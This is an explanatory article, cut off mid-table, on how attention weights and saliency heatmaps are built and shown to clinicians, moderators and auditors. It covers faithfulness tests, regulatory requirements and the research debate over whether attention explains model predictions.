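# Attention and saliency displays in human oversight of AI: what they show and what they do to trust

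## What attention is and how it is turned into a display

Attention is the operation that moves information between parts of the input in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models and many medical imaging models. It produces numbers called attention weights, which an attention display shows as highlighting or a heatmap over the original text or image. Developers offer these displays to clinicians checking a diagnosis, moderators reviewing a flagged post, and auditors, often presenting them as a view of what the system was considering.

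Some researchers want human overseers to see a model's attention. Others hold that attention weights do not explain a model's output and that nobody should present them as if they did. A third group takes a middle position and accepts the displays once someone has corrected the weights for what they leave out. Much of the dispute depends on what an attention weight measures and how many steps it takes to turn the weight into a display.

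### Tokens, queries, keys and value vectors

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in text and usually small square patches in images. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers, which the network then updates several times with information from the other tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and the form of attention described here.

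For each token the network computes a query, a key and a value vector. Queries and keys settle how much information flows between two tokens, and the value vector is the information itself. To update one token, the network takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token available to it, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by a constant and passes them through a function called softmax, which turns them into attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In matrix form, for all tokens at once:

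$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V hold the query, key and value vectors of all the tokens, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspected that vectors with many entries would otherwise produce scores large enough to hamper training.

Suppose a clinical note contains the words "denies chest pain", the network is updating "pain", and the scaled scores are 2 for "denies", 1 for "chest" and 0 for "pain". Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A display would colour "denies" most strongly. The colour would be the same whether or not the model had learned to treat "denies" as a negation, since that difference can lie in the value vectors and in everything the network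 computes afterwards. Value vectors also differ in length and direction, so tokens with equal weights can contribute unequally to the output, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, and Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, argue.

Softmax limits what any attention display can show. Because the weights sum to 1, a token gains weight only when others lose it, and all of the weight must be distributed even when no token is relevant. The weights also cannot be negative, so they cannot mark evidence against a conclusion. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) tried leaving out softmax in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* so that scores could be negative.

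### Heads and layers

A transformer runs several copies of this operation in parallel. Each copy, called an attention head, has its own learned queries, keys and value vectors. A layer combines the outputs of its heads and processes them further, and the next layer starts from the updated vectors. The 2017 model had eight heads per attention step and six layers in each of its two halves. Vaswani and colleagues noticed that different heads had learned different tasks, some apparently related to grammar, and suggested that, as a side benefit, attention "could yield more interpretable models".

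Later models produce many more sets of attention weights. BERT-base, a heavily studied language model, and ViT-Base/16, a common vision transformer, each have 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. ViT-Base/16 cuts an image into 196 patches, which it treats as tokens, and adds a classification token that gathers information for the final prediction. Each of these 197 tokens has its own set of weights in each head, so a single X-ray produces 28,368 sets of weights, and software could draw any of them as a heatmap.

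Research tools try to show many attention heads at once. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) introduced BertViz, which draws lines between words for whichever head and layer the user selects. In its head view, thicker lines stand for larger weights, according to *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019). The tool in *AttentionViz* (2023) lays out all 144 heads as a grid of small plots. A clinician or moderator has no time to study such a grid and will normally see one picture, so someone else has already chosen what it shows.

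### From thousands of maps to one picture

The choice of head alone can decide what an overseer sees. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined all 144 heads of a ViT-Base/16 on chest X-rays. On one image, a head in layer 8 placed 34.6% of its attention on a single corner patch that held a text label, and almost none on the lungs. The next most concentrated head put 12.4% on its top patch. A radiologist who saw only the layer 8 head would suspect that the model reads labels. In an average over all the heads, that head would add about 0.24 percentage points to the corner patch, less than half of the 0.51% that every patch would get if attention were spread evenly, so the spot might well disappear.

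It is hard to say which picture would be more accurate. The network in that comparison had learned from everyday photographs, not X-rays. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the head in a classifier trained on chest X-rays, the prediction changed for 10 of 200 images, about equally often whether or not the head had concentrated on the corner. They conclude that other heads carry the same information. The results would also fit a classifier that was little influenced by the label in the corner.

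Some developers average the heads instead of choosing one. *Focus on What Matters* (2025), which covers medical models that combine images and text, averages the maps of all heads in all layers. Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, follow another convention and use the classification token's attention in the final layer. By the later layers, each vector already mixes information from many tokens, so a weight on a word's position is no longer a weight on that word alone. Others pick a head by eye. *When Geometry Aligns* (2026) uses head 0 for its illustrations because the patterns looked compact and corresponded to regions that people can interpret. This is harmless enough when illustrating an image-processing method, but in a clinical product it would select for maps that look right.

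Whoever builds a display also has to choose a direction, because the weight that the classification token gives to a word differs from the weight that the word gives to the classification token. *Learning to Explain* (2026) keeps both weights for each head, on the grounds that averaging or using one direction may discard useful information. Mylonas and colleagues counted the options for text classifiers. One can average the heads, multiply them or select one, and do the same with the layers. There are four common ways to reduce the resulting table to one score per word. With H heads per layer and M layers, this gives (2 + H) × (2 + M) × 4 possible displays, or 784 for a model the size of BERT-base. For each input, they tested the candidates and kept whichever did best on a measure of faithfulness.

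The resulting numbers must still be given a scale and a colour. The best-documented procedures for this come from pathology. Many pathology models cut a digitised tissue slide into patches, sometimes thousands of them, and combine them in a weighted sum with one weight per patch, so there is mostly no need to choose a head and layer. In *Deep Learning-based Computational Pathology Predicts Origins for Cancers of Unknown Primary* (2020), the software scores patches of 256 by 256 pixels, then scores the slide again using patches that overlap by up to 90%. It converts each score to a percentile, averages the scores where patches overlap, applies a colour map and lays the result over the slide at half transparency. *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (2020) describes a similar procedure and states that the model itself predicts from patches without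 overlap. The fine detail in the heatmap therefore comes from the way it is drawn.

Converting attention scores to percentiles always puts a tenth of the patches in the top tenth, whether the weights were nearly equal or heavily concentrated. The linear method in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) rescales each slide's scores to run from 0 to 1. This preserves relative differences but gives every slide a patch at full intensity, even a slide with no tumour. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *DTFD-MIL*, argue more generally that the attention score is not a rigorous indicator of which patches are positive for disease.

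*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) demonstrates the scaling problem with a different kind of heatmap. It draws one unchanged explanation under four scales, and the results look visibly different. It recommends a common scale for a whole set of images, so that a strong colour means the same thing in each. The form of the display can also vary, and *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) renders the same kind of values as on-off masks, contour lines or continuous heatmaps. Colours can also suggest meanings that the weights do not have. The 2020 whole-slide procedure shows high attention in red and low attention in blue, and describes blue as "negative evidence". A low attention weight is only a small share of the total, so a pathologist who took blue as evidence against cancer would misread it.

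### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM heatmaps look much like attention heatmaps but are computed differently. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed the method for convolutional networks, an older type of image model that need not contain any attention. The user first names an output, such as "pneumonia". The method then computes gradients, which measure how much the score for that output would change if the values in the network's last convolutional layer changed slightly. It averages the gradients to get one importance figure for each of the layer's feature maps, multiplies each map by its figure, adds the results and sets negative values to zero. This produces a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in the networks they used, which software stretches over the image. A Grad-CAM map depends on the chosen output, so "cat" and "dog" give different maps for the same photograph, whereas an image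 classifier's attention weights are the same for every class. Both kinds of heatmap are called saliency maps, the general name for heatmaps of input importance. The labels used in the literature can be confusing because Chung and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to the last attention layer of a vision transformer.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and deletion tests

Because attention can be displayed in so many ways, people need some way to judge the displays. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to a person, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. Researchers had often conflated the two. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful and would rather measure degrees of faithfulness. They worry about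 explanations that are convincing but unfaithful. For example, a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending might take the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

They also describe a hypothetical system that meets one standard but fails another. It highlights random content words in a text when the model's output is correct, and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more sensible, so they rely on the model more when it is correct and make better decisions. Yet the highlighting has nothing to do with what drove the output.

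Whether a person likes a heatmap therefore cannot settle whether it is faithful. The usual alternative is a deletion test, which removes parts of the input and measures the change in the output, that is, the influence of those parts. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence, define two forms:

- Comprehensiveness is the model's probability for its original answer minus its probability after removal of the top-ranked words. A large drop means that the explanation found words with real influence.
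- Sufficiency is the original probability minus the probability when the model receives only the top-ranked words. Here a small drop is good, because it means those words were enough.

For explanations that give every word a score, they average the result over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

One of their datasets consists of articles on clinical trials, and the task is to infer whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. Attention was far more plausible than gradients, scoring 0.506 for agreement with the human-marked evidence against 0.016 for gradients and 0.014 for random scores. But removing the words with the most attention had no more effect than removing random ones. Comprehensiveness, which measures this effect, was −0.002 for attention, −0.001 for random words and 0.046 for gradients. We should not make too much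 of this single result. The model, a recurrent network with one attention step, was poor at the task (an F1 score of 0.429 out of 1), so there may have been little for any explanation method to detect. On film reviews, where the model scored 0.970, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.129, well above random words (0.058) and slightly below gradients (0.142).

Deletion tests have their own weaknesses. A model may not have been trained on text with missing words, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, warn that the change in output then reflects how the model handles unfamiliar input as well as the effect of the deleted word. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats all such tests as proxies whose results can vary with the task and the model, and considers measuring faithfulness an open problem.

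### What an overseer needs to know

The attention formula gives only the proportions in which a network adds vectors together. Nothing in it corresponds to "considering", which is what people do when they hold a fact in mind and weigh it. If an overseer takes a red patch to mean that the model considered that part of the input, the idea of considering comes from the overseer.

Before relying on a display, that overseer needs to know whether it reflects what drives the model's output and whether seeing it improves their own decisions. Deletion tests can help show the first, but only studies with people can establish the second. As the invented highlighter shows, a display can improve decisions without being faithful to the model. A faithful map may also fail to help if the person cannot tell from it when the model is wrong. The danger for the person is overreliance, which means following an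 AI system's advice when it is wrong. A convincing heatmap beside a mistaken diagnosis could plausibly encourage this. Expertise may offer only limited protection, as Jacovi and Goldberg point to earlier work in which even experts put too much trust in the faithfulness of explanations.

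## The case for showing attention to clinicians and moderators

A model computes attention weights and uses them to produce its answer. People who favour attention displays see this as the displays' main advantage over explanations constructed afterwards. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of more than 100 studies. Attention comes from the forward pass, the run of the network that produces the prediction, while Grad-CAM is a separate procedure applied to a trained model. An attention weight is the actual number by which the network multiplied a value vector, so nobody has to estimate it.

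The weights also take almost no computation to extract. Gradient-based maps need an extra backward pass through the network for each input, and methods that mask parts of an image need a new forward pass for every masked part, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* The more rigorous methods often take hours for a digitised tissue slide, according to Innani and colleagues.

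A map suggests to a busy reader where to look first. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, argued that pathology software should show doctors the regions of interest as well as a diagnosis. A map may also reveal that a model based its answer on the wrong part of the image. Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, describe chest X-ray models that recognised a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Such a model can have excellent accuracy figures but fail on patients who have no drain yet. They write that a correct answer with the wrong region highlighted "should raise an immediate red flag". They mostly discuss Grad-CAM and other saliency maps, but the argument also applies to attention if the weights reflect what the model used.

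### Attention pooling in pathology

Pathologists normally record one diagnosis for a whole slide without marking every cell that led to it. A slide is too large for a network to process in one piece, so developers split it into patches, but they have a label only for the whole slide. Learning from such labels is called multiple instance learning. In its basic form, a slide counts as diseased if at least one of its patches is.

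Before 2018, most methods combined the patches by taking a maximum or an average. Some scored each patch separately, which gave a map directly, but the patch scores had proved inaccurate. Ilse and colleagues used a weighted sum instead and let a small neural network learn the weights:

$$z=\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k h_k,\qquad a_k=\frac{\exp\{w^{\top}\tanh(Vh_k^{\top})\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\{w^{\top}\tanh(Vh_j^{\top})\}}$$

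$h_k$ is the vector that describes patch k, K is the number of patches, V and w are learned parameters, and z is the vector the model uses to classify the slide. Tanh squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. The small network has no queries or keys. It gives every patch a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. A second version multiplies the tanh output by another learned factor between 0 and 1, because tanh is almost linear for small inputs and might not capture complex relations.

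The case for attention is probably strongest here. Each patch affects the classifier only through its own term in the sum, $a_k h_k$, and through its effect on the other weights. Removing a patch with a weight near zero would therefore hardly change the result, although thousands of small weights can add up. A high weight is less conclusive, because the classifier may make little use of what that patch's vector contains.

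Ilse and colleagues were fairly careful in their claims. They wrote that a positive slide would "ideally" have its high weights on positive patches, and they described the weights as a proxy for patch scores. Training does not guarantee this placement because it rewards only the correct label for the slide, and a healthy slide has no diseased patches to highlight. Innani and colleagues likewise consider high attention easier to interpret when the prediction is positive.

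Attention pooling became a standard baseline in pathology research partly because researchers regard it as interpretable, according to *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*. In an experiment the paper describes, shuffling the recorded positions of each slide's patches, while keeping all the patches, hardly changed the results of several models designed to use position. This should make people cautious about reading too much into the maps. The original pooling formula ignores position altogether. A model may have used only the number of patches with a certain appearance, even though a pathologist who sees a red area around a group of glands could easily suppose that it used their arrangement, which matters for grading prostate cancer.

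Paige Prostate, software that helps pathologists find prostate cancer in biopsies, shows less than a heatmap. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2021. According to the authorisation, the pathologist reviews the slide first, and the software then gives the coordinates of the single location most likely to contain cancer. This is enough to prompt a second look without implying anything about how the software weighed the rest of the slide.

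Innani and colleagues recommend attention overlays as a quick check that a model is using tumour tissue or dividing cells rather than pen marks or tissue folds. They do not consider the overlays a sufficient explanation. Before anyone claims that a highlighted region drove a prediction, they want a deletion test or a similar check of its influence.

### Patient records and highlighted words

Models have used attention over patient records since at least *RETAIN* (2016), in which Choi, Bahadori and colleagues predicted heart failure from the medical codes of a patient's past visits. One set of attention weights covers the visits, and another covers the diagnoses, drugs and procedures within each visit. The rest of the model is simple enough that Choi and colleagues could calculate, from the weights and the model's other terms, how much each code raised or lowered the prediction. That calculation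 is more informative than a plain attention display, which cannot show that something counted against a diagnosis.

Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) built a model that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to clinical notes, described in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*. Each code has its own attention weights over the note, so the highlighted words change with the code the reader chooses. They asked a physician to rate how informative the selected passages were, which tests plausibility.

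The equivalent for a moderator is a display that marks the words behind a toxicity or hate-speech score, so that the moderator can go straight to the offending phrase in a long post. *HateXplain* (2020), by Mathew, Saha and colleagues, provided about 20,000 social media posts in which annotators had marked the words that justified a label of hateful or offensive. Developers can train a model's attention weights to fall on the marked words. Mathew and colleagues found that this training reduced unintended bias against the communities that the posts target. They also found that models with high classification accuracy did not score well on plausibility or faithfulness. Training on people's marks makes a display look right almost by construction, so a display that looks right is weak evidence that the marked words influenced the score.

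Some word highlighting comes from models trained to predict which words people would mark, rather than from attention. In a 2021 competition on toxic-span detection, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues asked entrants to find the exact stretches of text that made a post toxic. Entrants could train a model on stretches that people had marked, or extract the words from an ordinary toxicity classifier. If a platform showed highlighting from the first kind of model beside a separate classifier's score, the classifier might have relied on other words, and the moderator could not tell this from the screen.

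### Agreement with radiologists

A map that usually matched the areas experts mark would be useful as a pointer, whatever else it showed. Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle (2026) looked for such agreement in *Is our attention misplaced?*, using 18,000 chest X-rays and 10,000 mammograms. They trained vision transformers and convolutional networks to separate healthy images from diseased ones. For the transformers, they drew maps by attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace information from the input patches to the later layers. For the convolutional networks, they covered parts of the image with a grey square to measure each part's influence on the output. They then reduced each map to highlighted and blank pixels and counted how many matched the radiologists' annotations.

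| Images | Model | Test accuracy | Pixel agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Convolutional network | 70.4% | 88.1% |
| Chest X-rays | Vision transformer | 77.4% | 94.7% |
| Mammograms | Convolutional network | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| Mammograms | Vision transformer | 95.5% | 97.0% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the transformers' attention is not misplaced, but maps that highlight very little could also produce their high agreement figures. Their measure counts a pixel as agreement when both the map and the radiologist leave it blank. If a radiologist's box covers a tenth of an X-ray, an entirely blank map agrees with it on 90% of the pixels. On a healthy X-ray, which has no box, a blank map agrees on 100%. The accuracy, sensitivity and specificity they report imply that about two thirds of the chest X-rays in the test were healthy. A blank map would then score 95% overall if the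 boxes covered 15% of each diseased image on average.

The difference between the models is also hard to attribute to attention, because the transformers were pre-trained on medical images of the same type, while the convolutional networks had learned their features from everyday photographs. The two kinds of map also came from different methods. Despite its higher agreement, the transformer detected only 61% of diseased cases on chest X-rays, compared with 79% for the convolutional network.

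### Using attention to find out why medical models fail

Liu and colleagues used attention maps to investigate whether eight medical models that answer questions about images perform poorly because they lack medical knowledge or because they fail to use the right part of the image. With three doctors, they assembled about 28,000 questions, each paired with a box around the organ or lesion that the question concerns. For each question, they took the attention weights from the last piece of text to each image patch and averaged them over the heads in a layer. They then adjusted the result using the map that the same model produced when asked for a general description of the image.

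Their simplest measure, the attention ratio, is the share of attention mass inside the box divided by the share of the image the box covers. If a box covers 10% of the image and receives 30% of the attention mass, the ratio is 3. An even spread would give a ratio of 1. In all eight models, attention matched the boxes less well on medical images than on everyday photographs across most layers. A general-purpose model showed the same weakness on medical images. Liu and colleagues infer that medical models often fail to base their answers on the clinically relevant region.

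This inference depends on the attention weights reflecting what the models use. Liu and colleagues found some evidence that they do by changing the weights. They selected the 20 heads whose attention best matched the boxes in everyday photographs and averaged their attention to choose which patches to keep. At one layer, they blocked the question from receiving information from the other patches. Without retraining, one model's average accuracy rose from 65.3% to 68.4% on four sets of medical questions, and from 71.3% to 74.4% on a fifth that covers eight types of imaging.

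So attention at that layer does affect the answers, but it is less clear that the exact location of the attention matters. Average accuracy on the four sets stayed between 68.0% and 68.5% whether the cut-off was at the 30th percentile of attention or the 90th, so discarding far more of the image made almost no difference. A comparison with randomly chosen patches would help settle this.

Five experienced clinicians also compared the maps from before and after the change in 20 cases. The two maps were unlabeled and in random order, and the clinicians chose the one that seemed more clinically reasonable and trustworthy. They preferred the altered version 76% of the time and commented on its better focus and reduced noise. Liu and colleagues present this as an improvement in trustworthiness. However, the procedure removes weak attention, so we would expect the map to look cleaner. The clinicians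 were judging how the maps looked, so we can't infer from their preferences whether either version would help them notice a wrong answer.

The main part of this study supports showing attention maps to developers and auditors more strongly than showing them to clinicians at the bedside. An auditor with thousands of maps can detect a general tendency even if many individual maps are noisy, whereas a clinician has only one map for one patient.

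### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For interpretation, it gives "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what to take into account. A provider could offer an attention display as one of these tools, but the article does not require one or any other particular kind of explanation. It also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output, so a display that encouraged overreliance would work against the article's aim.

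These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The regulation also allows the Commission to limit several requirements, including Article 14, where a product's own safety law gives equivalent protection. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), describes a further proposal to make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. Annex III does not list the moderation of online posts, so Article 14 will probably not apply to most moderators' displays.

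Commentators disagree about whether the Act entitles patients to an explanation. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, reads it as giving them legal grounds to seek one, while Aktas and colleagues hold that its individual right to an explanation does not apply to medical devices. The Act's wording supports the second reading for most devices, because the right covers only systems listed in Annex III. Ankolekar also notes that neither the Act nor EU data protection law specifies what a meaningful explanation requires.

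In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can examine the basis for its recommendations. A 2016 law exempts some decision support software that meets four criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that, under the fourth, the software must be intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on them. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on these criteria. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends stating the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm, but this list does not include an attention map. The National Law Review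 reports that the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it.

Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. Adding a heatmap to an X-ray tool therefore cannot exempt it from FDA regulation. Innani and colleagues complain that neither the FDA nor the European approval system specifies what counts as sufficient evidence of explainability. They would make the requirement depend on risk. A visual display might be enough for software that pre-screens slides, while high-risk uses would need several explanation methods and tests at more than one institution.

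### What the case assumes

The arguments for showing attention rest on different assumptions about the weights. A map that suggests where to look only has to coincide with disease often enough to save time, even if the model based its answer on other parts of the image. A map meant to expose a model that uses the wrong evidence has to be faithful, because an unfaithful one could highlight the lung while the model relied on a label in the corner. The weights are part of the computation, but this helps an overseer only if a large weight tends to mean a large influence on the output.

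This way of exposing errors also works only when the error has a visible location. Aktas and colleagues mention mammography models that learned the image characteristics of a single manufacturer's machines. Those characteristics can be spread over the whole image, so no highlighted patch would identify them. Even a model's reliance on the chest drain might go unnoticed, because the drain can lie so close to the collapsed lung that a coarse map would look reasonable.

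Finally, the case assumes that readers will treat a highlighted region as something to check. Aktas and colleagues advise radiologists to confirm a finding independently even when the heatmap is correctly placed, which takes up some of the time the display is meant to save. Pathologists often have to leave the slide viewer to see an explanation, and Innani and colleagues call for studies of how pathologists use these displays. Developers have added explanations much faster than anyone has evaluated them. In a systematic review cited by Aktas and colleagues, 179 of 490 deep-learning studies in radiology included some form of explanation, and only one used a formal measure of its quality.

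## The case that attention weights do not explain predictions

Before 2019, language researchers often presented attention weights as a view into how a model worked, but few had checked whether the highlighted words were responsible for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in *Attention is not Explanation*. Their examples of work that had presented attention this way included RETAIN and a model that assigns medical codes to clinical notes, and they admitted that one of the two researchers had made similar claims. They concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations and that nobody should treat it as though it did.

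Most of the experiments in "Attention is not Explanation" used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. It produces one vector per word, called a hidden state. A single attention step combines the hidden states in a weighted sum, which goes to a small classifier, so each text has only one set of attention weights. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, answering questions about a passage, detecting diabetes from a hospital discharge summary, and telling chronic from acute anaemia.

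### Comparing attention with other measures of importance

If large weights mark the words that matter, removing those words should change the output most. Jain and Wallace deleted one word at a time, a procedure known as leave-one-out, and also calculated a gradient for each word. They compared the word rankings from each method with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 when they agree no more often than chance.

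For the recurrent model, the average τ between attention and leave-one-out ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the dataset and the class. Between attention and gradients, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.44 means that the two rankings put 72% of word pairs in the same order. A τ of 0.05 means they do so for 52.5% of pairs, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and the arbitrary ranking of those words could lower the correlation between attention and other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but doubted that it explained their result. The correlation between gradients and leave-one-out was, on average, more than 0.2 higher than the correlation of attention with either. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention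 and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Noise from irrelevant words should have lowered those figures too. They left open the possibility that attention agrees with the other measures on the top few words, which are the ones a person notices in a heatmap.

### Changing the weights and keeping the answer

In their second test, they randomly shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times, left the rest of the network unchanged, and took the median change in the output. If the heatmap showed why the model gave its answer, moving the weights to other words should usually change that answer. For many texts the output hardly changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words.

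They also searched for the most misleading heatmap for each text, using optimisation to find attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that do not overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum.

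In one example, the model gave a hostile film review a score of 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. The original heatmap suggested that "waste" was responsible. The search moved the attention to "was", and the score was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words could not both be responsible, so a reader shown either heatmap would be misled.

Diabetes was an exception. When the model detected the disease, changing the attention weights changed the prediction substantially, probably because a few words in the summary are almost certain signs of it. This is what the reader of an attention display would expect, but a clinician probably needs the least help with notes that state the diagnosis so plainly.

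The median change may also understate the effect of shuffling. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, repeated the shuffling on similar models and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. F1 fell by only 3.9 points on news articles, from 95.9, but by 13.4 on long film reviews and 22.4 on the anaemia dataset, and it fell to zero on the diabetes dataset. The weights clearly affected some predictions, and more so in datasets with longer texts.

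### Removing the items with the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), working independently, used a test in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that was easier for attention weights to pass. They left the text unchanged and removed hidden states at the attention step by setting their weights to zero, then scaled up the remaining weights to sum to 1. The test shows only whether the weights reflect importance within the attention step. It does not check whether a hidden state still represents the word at its position.

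"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested models that sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings in film, product and business reviews. The main model applied attention first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and Serrano and Smith tested the second step. They compared the effect of removing the sentence with the highest weight with the effect of removing a random other sentence. The top sentence nearly always had the larger effect, and when it did not, the two weights tended to be close. So the weights carried some information about importance.

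However, the effect was often tiny. Removing the top sentence changed the model's decision in only about 9% to 14% of texts, and in 84% to 90%, neither removal changed it. This is partly expected, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. Still, most texts had ten or fewer sentences, and Serrano and Smith were surprised that the top one mattered so little. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) summarises their work as showing that removing tokens with little attention sometimes caused "catastrophic failures", a stronger claim than these results support.

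Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random ranking and with one based on gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight affects the decision. The attention ranking usually needed fewer removals than the random one but clearly more than the gradient ranking. In every model that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention step, the gradient ranking changed the decision first at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

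The amount of mixing between words strongly affected how many items had to be removed before a model changed its decision. Recurrent models that applied attention directly to words often kept their decision until most of the items were removed. Models that mixed each word only with its close neighbours changed their decision much sooner. In models with no mixing, removing a far smaller share of the items was enough to change the decision, and attention ranked the items about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator of it.

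### Why recurrent models tolerate changed weights

A recurrent network can spread the evidence from one word across the hidden states of all the others. If the hidden states $h_i$ all end up close to some common vector $h$, the attention weights $\alpha_i$ hardly matter, because they sum to 1:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i h_i \approx h\sum_i \alpha_i = h$$

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) measured how closely the hidden states of an LSTM point in the same direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. The averages ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets, far above those for unrelated vectors. The alignment is far from perfect, but it helps explain why shuffled attention weights can produce nearly the same weighted sum of hidden states.

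Tutek and Šnajder examined the final classifier. Because it is linear, its score is the attention-weighted average of the scores it would give to each hidden state alone. In an ordinary LSTM, the hidden states at most words in an example sentence, including neutral words, had nearly the same score as the whole sentence. Moving attention from "waste" to "was" therefore changes the prediction little if the hidden states at both words have similar scores.

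Tutek and Šnajder then trained models with a penalty for hidden states that moved too far from the original vectors of their words. The F1 score on long film reviews dropped slightly, from 88.3 to 87.1, but shuffling the attention weights now lowered it by 43.3 points instead of 13.4. This is good evidence that the mixing of information across hidden states caused much of the tolerance to shuffling, but weaker evidence that the new heatmaps were faithful. They warn that their method is not foolproof.

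### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the experiments with altered weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights inserted afterwards do not belong to any model that training produced. Jain and Wallace had also searched separately for each text to find altered weights that preserved the output. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to preserve one output, and its success is unsurprising.

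This objection is weaker against Serrano and Smith. They also changed the attention weights of trained models, but they did it to measure the effect of removing some of them and did not offer the altered weights as a rival explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. They trained the same LSTM with its attention weights frozen so that every word counted equally. On the two news datasets, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The loss was larger for diabetes (0.775 to 0.706) and anaemia (0.938 to 0.899). When Tutek and Šnajder made the weights equal only after training, the score on one of these news datasets fell by 9.8 points, because the rest of the network had been trained together with the learned weights and had come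 to depend on them.

They also trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary when no one manipulates them. The weights were fairly stable on short film reviews but varied a great deal on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, which made the extreme alternatives Jain and Wallace had found for those summaries less remarkable. This is not very reassuring for an overseer, because retraining the same system could change the heatmap for the same patient.

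Their third test was whether the learned weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They built a simpler network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, and imposed a fixed set of weights on it. The F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
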